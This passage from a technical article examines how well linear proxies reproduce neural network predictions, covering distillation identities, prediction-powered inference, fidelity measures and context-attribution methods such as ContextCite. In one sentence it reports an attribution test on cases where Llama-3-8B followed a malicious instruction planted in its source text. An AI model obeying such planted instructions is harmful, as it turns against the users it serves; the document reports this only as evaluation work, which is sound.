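$$w_f=\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)+\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,f-y)=w_y+w_{f-y}$$

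The linear fit to the teacher equals the linear fit to the labels plus the linear fit to the teacher's errors.

Suppose the only feature is whether a patient has diabetes, and 20% of patients without diabetes and 50% of patients with it have heart disease. The network's average probabilities for the two groups are 25% and 45%. The direct fit gives diabetes a weight of 0.30, and the proxy gives it 0.20. The network's average error is $+0.05$ for patients without diabetes and $-0.05$ for patients with it, so the linear fit to the errors has a weight of $-0.10$, which equals the proxy's weight minus the direct fit's.

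If the errors are uncorrelated with the features, $w_{f-y}$ is zero and the two fits coincide in large samples. This happens when the network returns the true probability for every patient. *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2017) points out that the best linear predictor of an outcome is also the best linear approximation to the outcome's expected value given the features. For a yes-or-no outcome, that expected value is the true probability, so fitting such a network's outputs would lead to the same weights as fitting the labels, given enough patients.

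On the patients used in the fit, the proxy can't win. Least squares on the labels finds the linear function with the smallest squared error against the labels, and any other linear function has a larger one. Writing $s_y$ for the direct fit and $s_f$ for the proxy, the excess is

$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-s_f(x_i))^2-\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-s_y(x_i))^2=\frac1n\sum_i \big(s_f(x_i)-s_y(x_i)\big)^2$$

In the diabetes example, the two fits differ by 0.05 for every patient, so the proxy's mean squared error is 0.0025 higher. The proxy can only have an advantage on new patients.

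The same condition applies to cross-entropy. With $s=b+w^\top x$, the loss for one patient simplifies to $\log(1+e^{s})-ps$, so the total loss depends on the targets only through the sums $\sum_i p_i$ and $\sum_i p_ix_i$. If the network's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the features, both sums are the same for the soft labels as for the hard ones, and so are the fitted weights. Squared error on logits doesn't allow this comparison, because the logit of a 0 or 1 label is infinite.

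Training pushes a network towards this condition. For a network with one hidden layer and $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight $a_{ji}$ is the sum of $(p-y)\,v_j\,x_i$ over the patients for whom hidden unit $j$ is on. When training has fully converged without a penalty on the weights, this sum is zero for every feature, and so is the corresponding sum for the constant $b_j$. If $v_j$ is nonzero, the errors are then uncorrelated with the features among these patients. If at least one such unit is on for all the training patients, this holds across the whole training set, and a proxy fitted to the network's probabilities for those patients reproduces the direct fit exactly. In practice, people often stop training early or penalise large weights, and the condition then holds only roughly.

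### Insurance costs and house prices

Eshbaugh compared the two fits on real data. For each dataset, the study trained a linear regression on the true outcomes, a neural network on the same outcomes, and a linear proxy on the network's predictions. All the outcomes are amounts, so these are regressions and not classifiers. Eshbaugh measured fidelity by a linearity score,

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

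where $g$ is the proxy. This is the proxy's $R^2$ against the network. It measures how close the network's function is to linear, whatever the shape of the data.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on noisy values of $x\sin x$ for $x$ between $-4$ and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, while the linearity score and the $R^2$ of both linear models were about $-0.01$.

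The network for the insurance costs mentioned earlier had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Its linearity score was 0.92, but the proxy's $R^2$ against the true costs was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the direct fit. By the identity, the network's errors must have had a linear trend, because otherwise the proxy would have matched the direct fit.

That trend is surprisingly large. If the direct fit is close to the best possible linear predictor, the trend accounts for $0.78-0.67=0.11$ of the variance in costs, while the network's entire squared error is only 0.13. Subtracting a weighted sum of the features from the network's predictions would then remove most of its error and raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training is unlikely to leave such a large and easily corrected error, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the proxy. The identity is exact only when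 both linear models are least-squares fits to the same cases and are scored on those cases. The slightly negative scores for $x\sin x$ show that these conditions weren't met, since a least-squares fit with a constant can't have a negative $R^2$ on its own cases. A loss of 0.11 is therefore probably not typical.

In the experiment on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network with 128 hidden units on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. To include cases outside the network's training range, Eshbaugh tested the network and its proxy on the two ends of the distribution as well as the middle. The root mean squared errors below, from Eshbaugh's poster, are measured against the true prices.

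| Homes by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The proxy follows the network about equally well in the middle and at the top of the price range, but its predictions are much less accurate than the network's in the middle and more accurate at the top. The network's curves fitted the middle range and didn't extend well to expensive areas, where a straight line made smaller errors. The comparison doesn't include a linear model fitted directly to the labels, so it doesn't show whether that would have predicted even better.

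### Less noise in each case

The strongest reason to expect soft labels to help is that they are less noisy. A patient with a 30% risk has a label of 0 or 1. If the network returns 0.3 for that patient, its output gives the risk directly, whereas estimating it from labels would take many similar patients.

With one standardised feature, the standard error of a least-squares weight is roughly the square root of the residual variance divided by the number of patients. Suppose label noise contributes 0.15 to the residual variance and the departure of the true probabilities from a straight line contributes another 0.01. With 400 patients, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/400}=0.020$ when fitting to labels and $\sqrt{0.01/400}=0.005$ when fitting to the exact probabilities. Reaching 0.005 with labels would take 16 times as many patients.

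No network supplies exact probabilities, though. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) describes distillation as trading variance for bias, because a trained teacher reduces the variance of the labels but may be biased. Suppose the clinic uses a network from another hospital, and the network's errors shift the weight by 0.015. With 400 patients, the typical error of the proxy's weight is then 0.016, compared with 0.020 for the direct fit. With 1,600 patients, the proxy's error is 0.015, but the direct fit's has fallen to 0.010. The other hospital's network therefore makes the weight more accurate when the clinic has few labelled patients, but less accurate when it has many. A network trained on the clinic's own 400 labels would help less, because the noise in those labels also affects the network.

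Soft labels look better in experiments with flexible students. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) trained small networks to distinguish handwritten digits above 4 from the rest, using a teacher with 512 hidden units and 98.34% accuracy.

| Hidden units in the student | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
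| 6 | 95.33% | 96.00% |
| 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |

The gain is largest for the smallest student, but the paper's explanation doesn't extend to a student with no hidden units, so that student may not gain even more. Mandal and colleagues prove bounds on how many hidden units gradient descent needs to reach a low error, and for classes that are hard to separate, the bound is lower with soft labels. Training a small network can end in poor weights, which soft labels may help it avoid, but least squares and logistic regression have no poor local optima.

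Other results with flexible students have the same limitation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled six teachers into five kinds of student that classify sprays of particles from collisions. All 30 students had a higher AUC than the same networks trained without a teacher, but the distilled students also learned from the true labels. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) found that distillation results depended strongly on the kind of student, and that tree-based students kept more of their teachers' performance than small neural networks did.

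### Patients without known outcomes

A network can also provide targets for patients whose outcomes are unknown. *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings* proposes training a flexible model on the labelled cases, using it to fill in outcomes for the unlabelled ones, and fitting the linear model to those filled-in outcomes. The result is a linear proxy fitted on new cases, but it is meant to predict outcomes rather than describe the flexible model.

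Extra patients without outcomes improve the weights only if the true relationship is curved. The best line then depends on the mix of patients, which can be estimated more precisely from a large unlabelled group. *Semi-Supervised linear regression* (2016) gives an estimator that uses this information to beat ordinary least squares in large samples. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) reports that the gain grows with the departure from linearity, but questions the value of a linear model when that departure is large. A nonlinear model would then predict better, and the weights may mean little.

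The earlier numbers show how small the gain can be for yes-or-no outcomes. With 400 labelled patients and unlimited unlabelled ones, even a very good method removes only the 0.01 that comes from the curve. The label noise of 0.15 remains because the network learned from the same 400 labels, so the standard error falls only from 0.0200 to 0.0194. If the label noise were 0.01 and the curve contributed 0.15, the standard error would fall from 0.0200 to 0.005.

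A network can do much more for the clinic when it learned from labels the clinic doesn't have, such as those of 100,000 patients elsewhere. The danger is then its bias, which a few labelled patients can correct. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this by fitting one weighted sum to the network's predictions for unlabelled cases and another to its errors on labelled cases, and subtracting:

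$$\hat w=w_f^{\text{unlabelled}}-w_{f-y}^{\text{labelled}}$$

This rearranges the identity and estimates each part on the cases available for it. In the diabetes example it gives $0.20-(-0.10)=0.30$, the weight from the labels. If both groups were the same patients, the result would always equal the direct fit, so all the gain comes from the additional patients. The network must not have been trained on the labelled patients, because its errors on them would be too small.

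The correction adds noise when the network is poor. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes an extension, PPI++, that multiplies the contribution of the predictions by a factor. When the factor is zero, the method returns the fit to the labels alone, and larger factors give the network more influence. *Prediction-Powered Linear Regression* (2026) similarly uses a setting between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the predictions are. In all these methods, the corrected weights describe the outcomes rather than the network.

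The teacher may also have richer inputs than the proxy, such as a heart scan that the clinic's rule can't use. The identity still holds, with $x$ standing for the proxy's features only. Richer inputs make the soft labels vary more among patients with the same $x$. For example, if a group of patients all have a 50% risk given their age, blood pressure and cholesterol, their true outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If a scan separates them into equal groups with risks of 10% and 90%, the soft labels have a variance of 0.16, whereas a perfect network without the scan would give every patient 0.5 and add no variance. A perfectly informative scan would make the soft labels identical to the true outcomes. Such a teacher helps by providing nearly correct outcomes for patients whose true outcomes are unknown.

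### Students that see only predictions

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) is a theoretical study of linear students that never see a true label. In the main part of the paper, the teacher is linear too. Both models are ridge regressions, which use least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, and the student is fitted to the teacher's predictions on new cases.

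With plenty of new cases, the student's weights are

$$w_{\text{student}}=(\mathrm{Cov}(x)+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the student's penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without a penalty the student copies the teacher exactly. With one, it shrinks the teacher's weights, most strongly in directions where the features vary little. This helps if the teacher's weights are too large because they fitted noise, and hurts if they are already too small. Dang and colleagues cite a proof by Moniri and Hassani that the student can't improve on a teacher whose penalty was too strong.

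They therefore combine the two models' predictions as $(1-\xi)f_{\text{teacher}}+\xi f_{\text{student}}$. With the best $\xi$, the combination is at least as accurate as either model and, under their assumptions, strictly better than the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. The best $\xi$ can be negative, which undoes some of the shrinkage, or greater than 1, which extends it. Adding unlabelled cases without changing the penalty doesn't always improve the result.

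Predictions alone can't determine $\xi$. If the true outcomes equal the teacher's predictions plus noise, the best value is 0, and if they equal the student's predictions plus noise, it is 1. The teacher's predictions are identical in both cases, so only true labels can distinguish them. A small labelled set is enough, because $\xi$ is a single number.

In one experiment, Dang and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to image features from a pretrained network. The images belonged to 100 classes, and 20% of the teacher's training labels were corrupted. Teacher and student used the same penalty.

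| Penalty | Teacher | Student | Best combination | $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.9% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 54.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 57.7% | 47.3% | 59.0% | −17.8 |

The teacher here is a model fitted directly to the labels. The student is more accurate than the teacher when the penalty is weak and much less accurate when it is strong. With a penalty of 0.1, the teacher is more accurate than the student at any penalty tested, so someone who still has the labels could get most of the benefit by tuning the penalty of the direct fit. Combining the teacher and student is slightly more accurate, but if the teacher is an MLP, the combined model is no longer a weighted sum.

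The paper also covers wrong labels in an idealised two-class problem, where cases of the same class have similar features and a share $\rho$ of the labels in each class is wrong. A penalised logistic regression fitted directly to these labels averages over similar cases, so it can correct the mistakes when $\rho$ is small. When $\rho$ is above some threshold, it reproduces them. Das and Sanghavi had shown that a second logistic regression, fitted to the soft outputs of the first, tolerates a larger share of wrong labels. Soft labels help here, but the teacher is a linear model rather than a neural network.

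Dang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's predictions don't, in general, preserve all the information in the original labels. If the teacher's penalty was badly chosen, someone with the labels can refit the model with a better one, but someone with only the predictions can't always correct the resulting errors.

### Counting the ordered pairs

For rankings, the teacher seems to offer far more information than the labels. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the labels order only the pairs that contain one ill and one healthy patient, while the network's probabilities order every pair, provided there are no ties.

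| Pair | Number of pairs | Ordered by labels | Ordered by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ill, one healthy | 90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Both ill | 4,950 | No | Yes |
| Both healthy | 404,550 | No | Yes |
| Total | 499,500 | 90,000 | 499,500 |

If the network ranks cases correctly, its outputs have a real advantage over the labels. Suppose two patients have risks of 30% and 10%. Their labels are the same 66% of the time, which leaves the patients unranked. The labels rank them correctly 27% of the time and incorrectly 7% of the time, whereas a good network always ranks them correctly.

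But the 499,500 comparisons come from only 1,000 probabilities, so they are far from independent, and one misjudged patient can affect 999 of them. Nearly all the additional pairs consist of two healthy patients. When the weights maximise Kendall's tau, these pairs make up 81% of the objective, so the fit may order healthy patients slightly better but separate them less well from ill patients. Weighting each pair by the difference between its two probabilities, as in the version of the objective that maximises expected AUC, reduces this problem. As with squared error, no weighted sum has a higher AUC on the fitting sample than the one that maximises AUC on the labels.

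The additional order is only as good as the teacher. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher, a logistic regression with 1,600 features, to memorise random labels, then fitted a student of the same kind to the teacher's logits for 80% of the cases. The teacher can memorise about 3,100 random labels, and all its weights can be recovered from about as many logits as there are features. Between these limits, the student gave the memorised label for at least 99% of the cases it was not fitted to. The hard labels of the other cases contain no information about these labels, so the teacher's logits were far more informative, but only about the teacher. Neither model can do better than guessing on new cases with random labels.

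### A score fitted straight to the labels

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built a readable score without a teacher network. The score measures how human a conversation partner seems, and they used it as a training signal to make language models more human-like. Their data came from 557 Turing test games. In each game, a judge talked to one person and one AI system and tried to tell which was which. The true answer was known for all 1,114 conversations.

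The language model GPT-5 picked the human in each game and gave reasons. The 2,735 reasons were condensed into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style," and GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement. A logistic regression used these ratings as features and fitted their weights directly to the human or AI labels. It classified 77.47% of conversations correctly in cross-validation. Keeping only the 16 statements with the largest absolute weights lowered accuracy to 77.12%. The final score is the sum of these 16 weighted ratings and a constant. Its AUC was 0.907 on 146 conversations from a separate study of cancer communication, half of them with an AI system.

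GPT-5 was more useful to Hasan and colleagues as a source of features than as a teacher. It correctly picked the human in only 64.81% of games, even though it saw both conversations side by side, while the human judges were correct in 54.58%. Fitting the weights to GPT-5's verdicts would have meant using labels that were wrong in more than a third of games, when the correct answers were available.

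They didn't train a network on the ratings, so it is unclear whether a network would have been more accurate than the weighted sum. This would be easy to test with 1,114 labelled conversations and 16 features. They could train a network on part of the data, fit one weighted sum to the network's outputs and another to the labels, and compare all three on the remaining conversations.

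## Measuring how closely the weighted sum follows the network

A weighted sum can closely match a network's probabilities without selecting the same patients for treatment, and vice versa. The best measure of fidelity therefore depends on how the clinic will use the score.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What hardly affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the probabilities close? | $R^2$ on probabilities | Whether a risk is 99% or 99.99% |
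| Are the logits close? | $R^2$ on logits | Errors near 50%, if other logits are extreme |
| Is the whole ranking similar? | Spearman's rho | Swaps between neighbours, even at the top |
| How often are two patients in the same order? | Kendall's tau | How far apart a reversed pair is |
| Would the decision be the same? | Agreement at a cut-off | Everything except the side of the cut-off |
| Would the same patients be chosen? | Overlap among the top $k$ | Order within the top $k$ and below it |

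$R^2$ is the same quantity as Eshbaugh's linearity score. On new cases, the squared correlation can't replace it because correlation misses constant shifts. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the correlation with the original logits at 1, but raises a patient's predicted probability from 50% to 73%. A score fitted to ranks must be converted to a probability or a logit before $R^2$ is meaningful.

$R^2$ on probabilities can differ widely from $R^2$ on logits. Suppose the network gives half the patients a logit of 6 and half a logit of −6, and the proxy gives them 3 and −3 respectively. $R^2$ is 0.99 on probabilities and 0.75 on logits. Now suppose the network gives a tenth of patients a logit of 10, a tenth −10, and splits the rest evenly between 0.5 and −0.5. A proxy that matches the extreme logits exactly but reverses the sign of all the others has an $R^2$ of 0.96 on logits and 0.23 on probabilities.

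Of the two rank correlations, tau is easier to explain to a doctor because it has a simple interpretation and rho doesn't. Without ties, the proxy and the network put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order, so a tau of 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs.

Agreement at a cut-off is misleading when the network flags few patients. If it flags 5 out of 100, a proxy that flags nobody agrees with it on 95%. A proxy that flags five patients, two of them correctly, agrees on only 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $a$ with the agreement $c$ expected by chance:

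$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Kappa is 0 for the proxy that flags nobody and 0.37 for the other one.

Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a weighted sum of attribute differences to a language model's choices. A separate judge that scored the attributes agreed with the sum's choice in about 77% of cases, but agreed on the most influential attribute in only about 61%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because chance agreement is less likely when there are more possible answers.

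### Errors among the highest scores

Suppose a proxy ranks 100 patients exactly as the network does, except that the top ten are in reverse order. The squared rank differences add up to $2(81+49+25+9+1)=330$, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times330}{100\times9{,}999}=0.998$$

This error is harmless for a clinic with ten appointments, but a clinic with only five would see none of the five patients that the network ranks highest.

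The table compares this proxy with two others. One swaps the top ten patients with the next ten, keeping the order within each group. The other reverses the order of the bottom fifty and ranks everyone else correctly.

| Error | rho | tau | Same decision, ten flagged | Overlap in top ten | Overlap in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten reversed | 0.998 | 0.982 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Top ten and next ten swapped | 0.988 | 0.960 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
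| Bottom fifty reversed | 0.750 | 0.505 | 100% | 10 | 5 |

The proxy with by far the lowest rho is the only one that always picks the right patients. Rho can be high despite so much error among the top ten patients because they form only 45 of the 4,950 pairs, and the patients in each of those pairs are at most nine places apart.

If the number of appointments changes from week to week, no single $k$ is right. Rank-biased overlap averages over all of them. With $A_k$ as the share of patients that the two top-$k$ lists have in common, it equals

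$$(1-r)\sum_{k\ge1} r^{\,k-1}A_k$$

where $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use it with $r=0.5$, which puts half of the weight on the single top item. The proxy with the top ten reversed then scores 0.016. With $r=0.9$ it scores 0.51, so anyone who reports this measure should also report $r$.

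### New patients and subgroups

Agreement on the cases used to fit the weighted sum overstates how closely it follows the network, whether the measure compares values or rankings. If the targets were random numbers, least squares with 13 features would still reach an average $R^2$ of $13/49=0.27$ on the 50 patients used in the fit, but $R^2$ on new patients would usually be negative. With 1,000 patients in the fit, the average would be only 0.013. The patients used to train the network are also a poor test, even if they weren't used to fit the weighted sum, because the network tends to be overconfident about them.

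Testing on held-out patients from the same clinic can't establish whether the proxy follows the network on unusual inputs. Belrose and Rigg tested their linear approximations on this point by using them to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. The examples caused the original network to err, which Belrose and Rigg take as evidence that the approximations also capture its behaviour outside the data.

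A high overall figure can also come entirely from differences between groups. Suppose 100 patients fall into ten age bands of ten, and the network ranks every patient in an older band above everyone in a younger one. A proxy that orders the bands as the network does but reverses the order of patients within each band has an overall rho of 0.980 and tau of 0.818, although both are −1 within every band.

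Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* ranks it as the most consequential way a single model for everyone can fail. A clinic should therefore compute its chosen measure separately by sex, age band, hospital and any other grouping where an error would matter.

Comparing $R^2$ between groups can mislead because it depends on how much the network's outputs vary within each group. If the proxy's typical error is 0.5 on the logit scale, $R^2$ is 0.94 in a population whose logits have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.49 in a group where the standard deviation is 0.7, even though the proxy is equally close to the network in both. Reporting the typical error beside $R^2$ shows whether a low value comes from a worse fit or from a narrower range of outputs. The low linearity score that Eshbaugh found for California homes at the bottom of the income range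 could reflect either.

Small groups also give noisy results. For two unrelated rankings of ten patients, rho has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.10 for 101 patients.

### Sentences as features: ContextCite

One of the most thorough tests of a linear proxy by rank correlation comes from ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that estimates how much each sentence in a source text contributed to a language model's answer. The method gives the model random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and records the probability of the original answer for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the model's logits.

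The experiments used 32, 64, 128 and 256 subsets, on up to 1,000 examples from each benchmark. The tasks included summarising news articles and answering questions from Wikipedia, and texts averaged 32 to 166 sentences, depending on the dataset. These small numbers of subsets are enough because usually only a handful of sentences matter for a given statement.

They measured fidelity with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For new random subsets of sentences, they added up the weights in each subset and computed Spearman's rho between these sums and the actual probabilities. They calculated the LDS separately for each sentence of an answer and then averaged the scores.

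With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included using the model's attention weights, using its gradients, and removing one sentence at a time. Using more subsets improved the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the scores as high but present them in graphs without stating the values.

A proxy can have a high LDS even if it captures the effect of only one sentence. Suppose the answer is more probable with every subset that contains a particular sentence than with any subset that doesn't, and half of the random subsets contain it. A proxy that gives this sentence a positive weight and every other sentence a weight of zero then has a rho of 0.87.

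The paper therefore includes a second measure, the drop in the answer's log-probability when the one, three or five highest-weighted sentences are removed. It also reports a test on cases where the model followed a malicious instruction planted in the text, so that instruction should have the largest weight. For one kind of attack on Llama-3-8B, it did in 90 of 91 cases.

LDS was lower when the features were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer can depend on many words, so a sparse fit misses some, and because words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. More subsets would help with the first problem but not the second.

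### What later work changed

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) separated these two problems by increasing the number of queries. For a text with 100 sentences, the budgets ran from about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, far more than ContextCite's. $R^2$ was measured on 1,000 held-out subsets for each input. The LASSO fit stopped improving as the budget grew, while a method that also models interactions between features kept improving and was on average 15% to 25% more faithful. When held-out fidelity levels off like this, more data won't improve the fit, because the form of the proxy limits it. A clinic can make the same check by refitting its proxy on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 patients.

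Other work has reduced the computation spent on queries. ContextCite fits new weights for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learn one coefficient for each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Scoring a new text then requires no removals, and they report results comparable to those of methods that use many. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many queries are needed to guarantee a good estimate of the effect of removing each sentence.

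A more basic problem is that the weighted sum may predict the effect of removing sentences perfectly and still mislead a reader who wants to know which sentences support the answer. If a language model learned a fact during training, removing the sentence that states the fact hardly changes the answer, so the sentence gets a weight near zero even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues point out that LDS can't detect this, because it is also based on removing text.

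They propose measuring the accuracy of the model's answers instead. For ContextCite with Llama 3 8B, the three highest-weighted segments alone recovered 63% of the accuracy gained from the full text, and removing them lost 50% of that gain. They also compared the rankings of segments before and after further training on some of the same material. The rank-biased overlap between the two rankings was only 0.42, although the texts were the same.

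### When training is random

Training a network twice on the same data gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the cases are random. This variation limits agreement when the proxy is meant to describe what training usually produces, or when the clinic retrains its network every year and keeps the old proxy. It doesn't limit fidelity to one particular network, because that network's outputs are fixed.

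Write a network's output for a case as $F+\varepsilon$, where $F$ is the average over many training runs and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation of this run. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of $\varepsilon$ divided by the variance of $F$ across cases. If the analyst averages the outputs of $R$ independent runs, and the proxy's errors are unrelated to $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{observed correlation}=\frac{\text{correlation with }F}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

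Even a proxy that follows $F$ perfectly can't score above $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply this formula to LDS in its original use, which is to test estimates of how training examples affect a network. Here each feature records whether one example was in the training set, and every value to be predicted requires retraining the network on a random half of the data. Their median estimates of $\lambda$ imply these ceilings:

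| Network and data | $\lambda$ | Ceiling, one run | Ceiling, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.45 on the photographs after one run per subset would look poor but be nearly perfect. The ratios don't apply in a clinic, where the signal is the difference between patients. That difference is usually much larger than the signal in these experiments, which is the effect of changing half the training set.

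The remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Suppose the average of two runs has a variance of 4.0 across cases, and the variance between runs for the same case is 1.2. Noise accounts for $1.2/2=0.6$ of the 4.0, which leaves a variance of 3.4 for $F$. The correction raises an observed correlation of 0.80 to $0.80\times\sqrt{4.0/3.4}=0.87$. Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904. Using it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run score from two runs per subset, with a half to a fifth as many retrainings in total. In their bounds, halving the error takes four times as many retrainings with the correction and eight times as many without it.

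A clinic can roughly estimate the ceiling from only two training runs. The correlation between the two networks' logits on held-out patients estimates $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the square root of that correlation estimates the ceiling for one run. If the two networks correlate at 0.90, the ceiling is about 0.95.

This ceiling doesn't apply when the proxy shares the run's peculiarities. A proxy fitted to one network can copy some of that network's $\varepsilon$, because for a fixed network $\varepsilon$ is a function of the features. *RidgeRank* (2026) gives an example from document search, comparing predicted and measured weights for combining two rankings. The predicted and measured weights had reliabilities (expected correlations between repeated measurements) of 0.903 and 0.863. When both are noisy, the ceiling is the geometric mean of their reliabilities, here 0.883. The observed correlation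 was higher, at 0.898, because both sets of weights came from the same annotations and so shared some errors.

Noise can also make a measure unusable. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine algorithms for estimating the influence of training examples. On neural networks, none of the nine looked better than chance when tested by removing one example and retraining. Six beat chance when measured by LDS, which removes many examples at once. A likely reason is that the effect of a single example is smaller than the difference between two training runs.

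Vary and colleagues also correct a bias in rho itself. When rho is computed on $n$ cases without ties, its expected value differs from the population value by

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{n+1}$$

Tau is usually closer to zero than rho, so small samples understate agreement. If rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.6, samples of ten patients give an average rho of about 0.745, and samples of 100 give 0.794. The unbiased estimate is $\big((n+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau\big)/(n-2)$. In the experiments, bias was the main source of error because averaging over many test cases cancelled most of the random error. For one subgroup of ten patients, the random error is larger than the bias, so the correction is more useful when a clinic averages rho over many small groups and compares the result with rho for all its patients.

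### Essay scores from 61 writing features

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, tried to reproduce the scores that neural networks gave to school essays. They trained six DeBERTa networks, which read the text itself, to score two qualities of writing for each of three assignments, with about 12,700 essays per assignment. They then described every essay by 61 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and word overlap between neighbouring sentences, and fitted four kinds of proxy to the networks' scores.

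| Proxy | Inputs | $R^2$ across the six networks | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Averages of six groups of features chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 | Essays used in the fit |
| Linear regression | Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | Essays used in the fit |
| Linear regression | Up to eight factors from a factor analysis | 0.43–0.86 | Essays used in the fit |
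| Random forest | All 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out essays |

Hemenway and Wolfe warn that the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because only the random forest was tested on new essays. The difference hardly matters here, since with at most ten inputs and more than 12,000 essays, overfitting can raise a linear regression's $R^2$ by only about 0.001. Correcting for it would widen the forest's lead.

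The larger problem is that Hemenway and Wolfe didn't fit a plain linear regression to all 61 features. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forest did better because of curved effects, interactions, or information lost when features were combined into a few summaries. The table still sets a lower limit on how well such a regression would fit. Each of the three regressions is a weighted sum of the original features with restrictions on its weights, because an average of features is a weighted sum of them, and so is a factor score as usually computed. A regression without those restrictions must fit the same essays at least as well, so its $R^2$ would be at least 0.43 for every network and at least 0.86 for one of them. That $R^2$ could be close to the forest's or far below it.

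Even the forest left 5% to 19% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may come from aspects of the text that the 61 features don't capture, so no proxy built on those features could explain it. A clinic's network and its proxy use the same features, which removes this source of error. Given enough patients, a flexible model fitted to the network's outputs should reach an $R^2$ close to 1 on held-out patients, and any remaining shortfall in the weighted sum's $R^2$ is due to its linearity.

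## What a weighted sum cannot reproduce

A weighted sum can't reproduce the effect of changing a feature when that effect depends on the patient's other features or on the feature's own starting value. How much fidelity the weighted sum loses as a result also depends on how fidelity is measured and on the mix of patients.

### Effects that depend on another feature

Suppose two networks each use the same two yes-or-no findings, and all four combinations are equally common. The first network returns 0.9 only for patients with both findings, and the second returns 0.9 only for patients with exactly one. The table below shows each network's outputs and the best least-squares fit to them.

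| Findings | First network | Weighted sum | Second network | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One of the two | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the weighted sum for the first network, each finding has a weight of 0.4. The sum is off by 0.2 for every patient, so its mean squared error is 0.04. The network's outputs have a variance of 0.12, which makes $R^2=1-0.04/0.12=2/3$. Fitting the network's logits instead gives the same $R^2$, because the network has only two output values. If tied patients share their average rank, Spearman's rho is 0.82, and no other weights give a higher rho.

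This loss comes from patients whom the network scores equally, not from pairs ranked in the opposite order. The weighted sum gives patients with one finding a different score from patients with none, while the network gives both groups the same score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the weighted sum flags exactly the patients that the network flags, so the loss doesn't affect a clinic that needs only the decision.

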